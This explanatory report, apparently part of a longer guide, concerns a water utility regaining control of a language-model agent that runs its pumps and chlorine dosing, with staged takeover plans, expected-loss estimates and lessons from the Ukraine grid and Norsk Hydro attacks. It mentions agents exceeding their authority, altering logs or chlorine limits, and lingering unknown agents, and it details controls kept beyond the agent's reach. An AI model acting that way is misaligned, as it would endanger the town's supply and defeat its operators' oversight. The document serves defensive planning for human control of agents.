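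Official advice would rule out much of what the utility's agent does. ASD's ACSC and its partners (the Five Eyes agencies) advise limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They warn that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The AI Security Institute similarly reports from earlier international exercises that small changes in method can greatly affect results. Until methods and standards mature, the Five Eyes agencies want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

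The OT guidance warns more narrowly against letting large language models make safety decisions, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. But CISA and ASD's ACSC see a place for AI in less critical work, such as predicting generator failures 30 days ahead. The stated risk there is that the owner replaces equipment too early.

Neither document bans deployment, and the Five Eyes guidance recommends doing it in phases, with an agent gaining autonomy gradually and losing it after failures. But supplying water to 200,000 people can hardly be called a low-risk task, and good drill results wouldn't change that, because they reduce the likelihood of harm more than its severity.

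### Tasks that are too fast for people

Others argue that keeping agents out of important work also has drawbacks, because some tasks happen too fast for human operators. Cyber defence is the clearest example. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of ASD's ACSC, expects that agentic AI could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". Ondrejka (2026) argues in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that defenders should have capable AI so that they can act faster than an adversary. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can react, but they gave the same warning about agent failures, which is a reason for caution.

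Speed is a good argument for automation, but not necessarily for a language-model agent. Conventional controls already correct a power grid's frequency within seconds. The case for an agent is stronger in cyber defence, where attacks may differ and nobody can write every response in advance. If people are too slow to do a task, they are also too slow to take it over, so the fallback must be automatic. Eurasia Review argues that in such cases people should set the limits in advance and mechanisms the AI can't rewrite should enforce them. Speed doesn't justify an exception for the utility's agent when it schedules pumps, because stored water usually gives people hours to act.

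More specific American guidance is coming. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced on 7 April that NIST would develop a profile, or set of risk management practices for operators, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. It is due to cover testing, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, and one example is an agent that responds to cyber incidents autonomously. NIST has invited operators and vendors to join a group that will comment on the work. The note gives no date for a draft, and none seems to have appeared by late October. The profile will apply NIST's general framework for AI risk, which is itself under revision according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, and the utility can't wait for either document.

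### The utility's decision

The utility has no drill results yet, so it can't complete its safety case. But it can decide on each of the agent's jobs separately, because they carry different risks.

| Job | Decision for now | What would justify more authority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering chemicals | Allow with narrower authority: a monthly limit that the purchasing system enforces | Several months in which the orders match staff's own stock counts |
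| Scheduling pumps | Advise only | Clean stand-down drills and partial takeovers, by day and night; then control of a few stations |
| Setting the chlorine dose | Refuse; the dosing controller uses a fixed dose per cubic metre, with regular sampling | Much better evidence on language models in safety decisions |
| Starting sub-agents | Allow only with separate credentials that expire within hours | Stand-down drills that account for every sub-agent |

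Refusing to let the agent control chlorine dosing may make the utility somewhat less efficient when the quality of the incoming water changes. If that proves expensive, the utility could consider a narrow dosing model like K-water's, which would be easier to test than a language-model agent.

### What should reopen the decision

Eurasia Review recommends a reassessment after a new model, an added tool, an expanded permission or a change in delegation, and before the agent's authority grows. The utility should also reassess after changes in its staff, equipment or test results.

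| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new model version | Repeat the simulation and stand-down drill before the new version gets any credentials |
| A new tool, permission or right to delegate | Update the inventories and hazard analysis, then test the block against the new route |
| Loss of trained staff | Check how many stations the rest can reach within an hour, and limit the agent to that number |
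| A failed drill | Return the affected job to advise-only mode until engineers have fixed the cause and repeated the test |
| An unverified drill | Grant no new authority until a repeat produces reliable records |
| A new housing estate, main or pump | Revise the fixed schedules and rerun the simulation |
| A near miss, or a serious incident at another user of the same model | Check whether the same cause exists at the utility, and narrow the agent's authority in the meantime |

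Staff loss is the easiest of these to miss. Vendors usually announce model updates, but nobody files a change request when an experienced technician retires. The approval should therefore expire after six months, so that the agent keeps its authority only if someone checks the staff list and the drill record and signs again.

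## Taking control back from an agent that already runs without a path

The utility has decided that its agent should only advise on pump scheduling and should not set the chlorine dose. But the agent already controls both, and the night operator has never scheduled all 14 stations by hand. The utility can stop the agent now and accept the disruption, or keep it running while staff build a safe way to stop it.

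### Stopping now or in a month

If stopping the agent today carries a 20 per cent chance of a supply failure costing €5 million, the expected loss (probability times cost) is €1 million.

Suppose also that a harmful event caused by the agent would cost €50 million. At 0.05 such events a year, the earlier estimate with takeover as the only protection layer, the expected loss from 30 more days is:

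0.05 × (30 / 365) × €50 million ≈ €0.2 million

The expected loss from waiting therefore looks about one-fifth that of the other option. The two losses would be equal at about 0.24 harmful events a year, which is a 2 per cent chance of one during the 30 days.

That rate is optimistic, because nobody has tested a takeover. If takeover always failed, there would be 0.5 events a year, and the expected loss from waiting would be about €2.1 million. If the controllers had independent limits that failed one time in ten, they would reduce that loss to about €0.2 million, so staff should first put the limits beyond the agent's reach, whichever option they prefer.

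Waiting also makes sense only if staff use the time. If they built nothing in 30 days, they would still face the €1 million expected loss from stopping, on top of the €0.2 million they had already risked by waiting. A manager should therefore set a deadline in advance, because each extra month will look cheap by itself, but five would carry the same expected loss as stopping on the first day.

A much shorter delay may be enough to make stopping safer. Waiting two days adds only about €14,000 to the expected loss. If the tanks are full and the vendor's engineers are available by then, the chance of a supply failure might fall from 20 to 10 per cent, which would reduce the expected loss by €0.5 million. Unless there are signs of trouble, the utility has little reason to stop the agent on the night someone discovers the problem.

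### When the agent may be compromised

The estimate of 0.05 is for an agent that occasionally makes mistakes. It no longer applies if staff find a login from an unfamiliar address, a sub-agent that nobody can explain, or pump commands that don't match the agent's own plan. If these signs raise the chance of a harmful event in the next 30 days to 10 per cent, waiting has an expected loss of €5 million, while stopping now costs €1 million. Stopping now is cheaper whenever that chance is above 2 per cent.

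An intruder may also take away operators' means of stopping a system. On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes operators watching the cursors move across their screens. The attackers had changed the passwords, so the operators could not log back in. In *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, CISA advises organisations to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

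Exceeding its authority is weaker evidence that an agent is dangerous, because this seems to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of the organisations surveyed had experienced it. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey, so the figure may be too high. Still, the utility should look at what its agent did before deciding how to respond. If the agent ordered from an unapproved supplier, staff can block its purchasing and leave the pumps alone. If it changed the chlorine limits or altered a log, they should use the emergency stop sequence.

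### Why expected loss can mislead

Suppose the 30 days also carry a one in 10,000 chance of a €2 billion disaster, such as a chlorine overdose that poisons much of the town. This adds €0.2 million to the expected loss, so waiting still looks cheaper. But a one in 1,000 chance would add €2 million and reverse the answer, and nobody at the utility could distinguish between the two probabilities.

An average is most useful to someone who can take the same gamble many times and absorb the losses. The utility takes this gamble only once, and its customers would suffer most of the harm.

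Stopping has a bad worst case too. A failed handover could leave 200,000 people without water for days, which might cost far more than €5 million. The utility therefore can't choose between the options just by avoiding the worst case. A more useful test is which worst case it can limit today. Engineers can switch chlorine dosing to a fixed dose per cubic metre within hours, and operators can keep the tanks fuller than usual. With both changes, the utility would have a better reason to use the 30 days.

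### What happened after two cyberattacks

No utility has published an account of taking its pumps or breakers back from a language-model agent. The closest evidence comes from organisations that returned to manual operation after an attack. They could not choose when to switch, so they probably had more difficulty than they would have had in a planned return.

In Ukraine, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a cyber security training organisation, reports that this restored all services within three to six hours. According to E&E News, crews could do this because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way.

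Restoring normal control took much longer. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says the companies were still operating substations manually more than two months later. The attackers had overwritten the software in devices that carried remote commands to the breakers, so repairing the control room's computers was not enough. Sobczak and Behr report that the companies also could not trust their networks. If the utility had to replace its station controllers or search them for hidden changes, its seven-day fallback might have to last for months.

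When ransomware blocked its computers on 19 March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro switched to manual operation "as far as possible", *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’* (Meyer, 2019) reported that day. The worst-affected division, which makes shaped aluminium parts, was running at 50 per cent of capacity by that Friday (Adomaitis, 2019). Five weeks after the attack, it was producing about 85 per cent of its normal output, according to Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019). Half capacity would not be enough for a water utility, because a town can't do without half its water for a week, whereas a factory can deliver the rest of its orders later.

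The company's other divisions produced close to normal amounts, though Hydro says they relied on labour-intensive manual procedures. Printed records were important. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes a Belgian sales manager who had printed the plant's entire order book a few hours before anyone identified the attack. A team in Hamburg had printed its list of 16,000 spare parts months earlier as part of an emergency plan. The article celebrates the staff and probably leaves out failed workarounds. The Belgian plant's manual system depended on luck, which the utility can avoid by printing its pump schedules, stock list and phone numbers now.

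### A staged return

If the agent appears healthy, the utility can take back control in six stages. If signs of an intruder appear at any stage, staff should abandon the sequence and use the emergency stop.

| Stage | Check that ends it | When to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the agent's authority | Every removed permission fails when engineers try to use it, and no new ones appear for a day | If supply needs a removed permission, an operator does the job by hand; restore the permission only if nobody can, and give it an expiry date |
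| Restore independent instruments | Readings match hand measurements for seven days, including a test on battery power | If a sensor fails or disagrees, move no more stations until someone repairs it |
| Retrain and staff the fallback | Every shift has two people who have written a day's timetable and switched a station to local control | If a shift has only one, pause; if staff can't manage the stations already moved, return some to the agent |
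| Return one station at a time | The first station runs on its fixed schedule for a week, and each later one for two days | If storage falls below 4,800 m³ or the station misses its scheduled flow, return it to the agent or send a crew to run it |
| Withdraw credentials as each function moves | A harmless test command fails, even from a session that was already open | If a necessary task stops, staff take it over; otherwise issue a narrower credential that expires |
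| Search for leftover jobs and accounts | Three months pass without an unexplained login, command, order or charge | If staff find one, update the inventories and start the three months again |

**Freezing authority.** From the first day, the utility gives the agent no new tools, permissions or kinds of sub-agent, and the vendor installs no model update that the utility hasn't tested. Engineers remove permissions that no current job needs and set the fixed chlorine dose. The freeze makes the agent less adaptable, so an operator must be ready to handle a burst main or open a reserve well. Staff should keep the withdrawal plan in files that the agent can't read.

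**Restoring instruments.** In Ukraine, the attackers also cut the backup power to a control centre, so its operators could no longer see what was happening on their networks. The utility's separate level sensors therefore need their own batteries and connection to the alarm panel. Someone should also check their readings against a measuring staff or gauge at each reservoir.

**Staffing.** Keeping one person at a post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees after allowing for holidays and sickness. Staffing all 14 stations would take about 70 people. Fixed schedules in the station controllers avoid most of that, but a second operator on every shift would still take about five people. The utility probably can't hire and train them within 30 days, so it may need to borrow staff from a neighbouring utility or bring back a retired pump scheduler. It serves a single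 town, which helps. Marty Edwards, who then directed the US government's industrial cyber security team, told E&E News that manual control is easier to maintain in one small region than across several states.

### Moving the stations

The first station to move should be one whose output the others can easily replace. If all 14 are the same size, each delivers about 230 m³ an hour at full output. Losing one at peak demand would drain less than 3 per cent of full storage in an hour, whereas losing all of them would drain 40 per cent. Operators would therefore have plenty of time to correct a mistake in the first fixed schedule.

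For several weeks, the agent and the staff would each control part of the same water system. If a staff-run station pumps more than the agent expects, the agent may reduce pumping elsewhere, and the reservoirs could fall if that station later stops. The agent should receive the fixed schedules as constraints. One named operator should be responsible for the total flow. Otherwise, the staff and the agent could each assume that the other would make up a shortage.

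*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) suggests running a damaged system as "operational islands" that staff can recover separately. It also suggests limiting each operator's workstation to one area, so that an intruder who takes it over can't open every breaker. Similarly, the utility could replace the agent's single pump account with 14 accounts, one for each station, and withdraw them one by one.

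Staff should switch the controller to local control, confirm the flow, and only then suspend the agent's account, because a station whose account disappears too early will run out of instructions. They should wait until after the trial to delete the account, so that they can still return the station to a healthy agent. They should suspend it even though the controller ignores it under local control, because a technician might switch the controller back to network control during a repair.

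If the instruments take a week and the training two more, the utility could attempt an emergency takeover after about 22 days. Moving the stations would then take another 33 days. At 0.05 harmful events a year, the expected loss over all 55 days is at most about €0.4 million, because the agent controls fewer stations as time passes. This is well below the €1 million for stopping at once, so the utility has no good reason to rush the last few stations to meet a 30-day deadline.

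### Retiring the agent

Most organisations seem to have no formal process for the last step, decommissioning the agent. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), only 21 per cent had one, and 19 per cent were highly confident that they fully retired their agents. More of them carried out the earlier steps, with 59 per cent clearly documenting an agent's purpose and 68 per cent reviewing its permissions.

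In the January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 82 per cent said they had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The survey did not focus on utilities. Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents, paid for it and helped write the questions, so the company had an interest in finding gaps in how agents are managed. But the respondents had little reason to exaggerate their own failings. About half had found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting systems, which are a good place for the utility to start its search.

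A leftover job may be hard to recognise if it uses a person's account. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68 per cent of organisations said they couldn't clearly tell AI agents' activity from people's. The utility can expose such jobs by changing every password and key that the agent has ever been able to read, including the engineers' own. Any job that still relies on an old one will then fail and leave a record. The utility should make these changes in office hours, with someone ready to restart any job that turns out to be necessary.

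Checking whether anyone still uses the nightly export of meter readings takes longer. Staff can ask each department about it, then pause it without deleting it. If the billing department uses the readings only once a month, nobody may complain for weeks. Paperwork similarly lagged behind production at Norsk Hydro. Claims Journal's *Norsk Hydro’s Production Near Normal after Cyber Attack* (2019) reports that more than two weeks after the attack, most of the company's operations were near normal, but reporting, billing and invoicing were still late. The three-month search can catch quarterly jobs, but an annual job would require a longer one.

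If the utility keeps the agent as an adviser, it can leave the agent one read-only account. If it retires the agent completely, the vendor should also delete the restart service, close the computing account and confirm in writing which copies and backups remain. Staff should first save the agent's notes on each station, which may hold a year of useful observations. An engineer should check those notes before anyone uses them to schedule a pump or train a successor.
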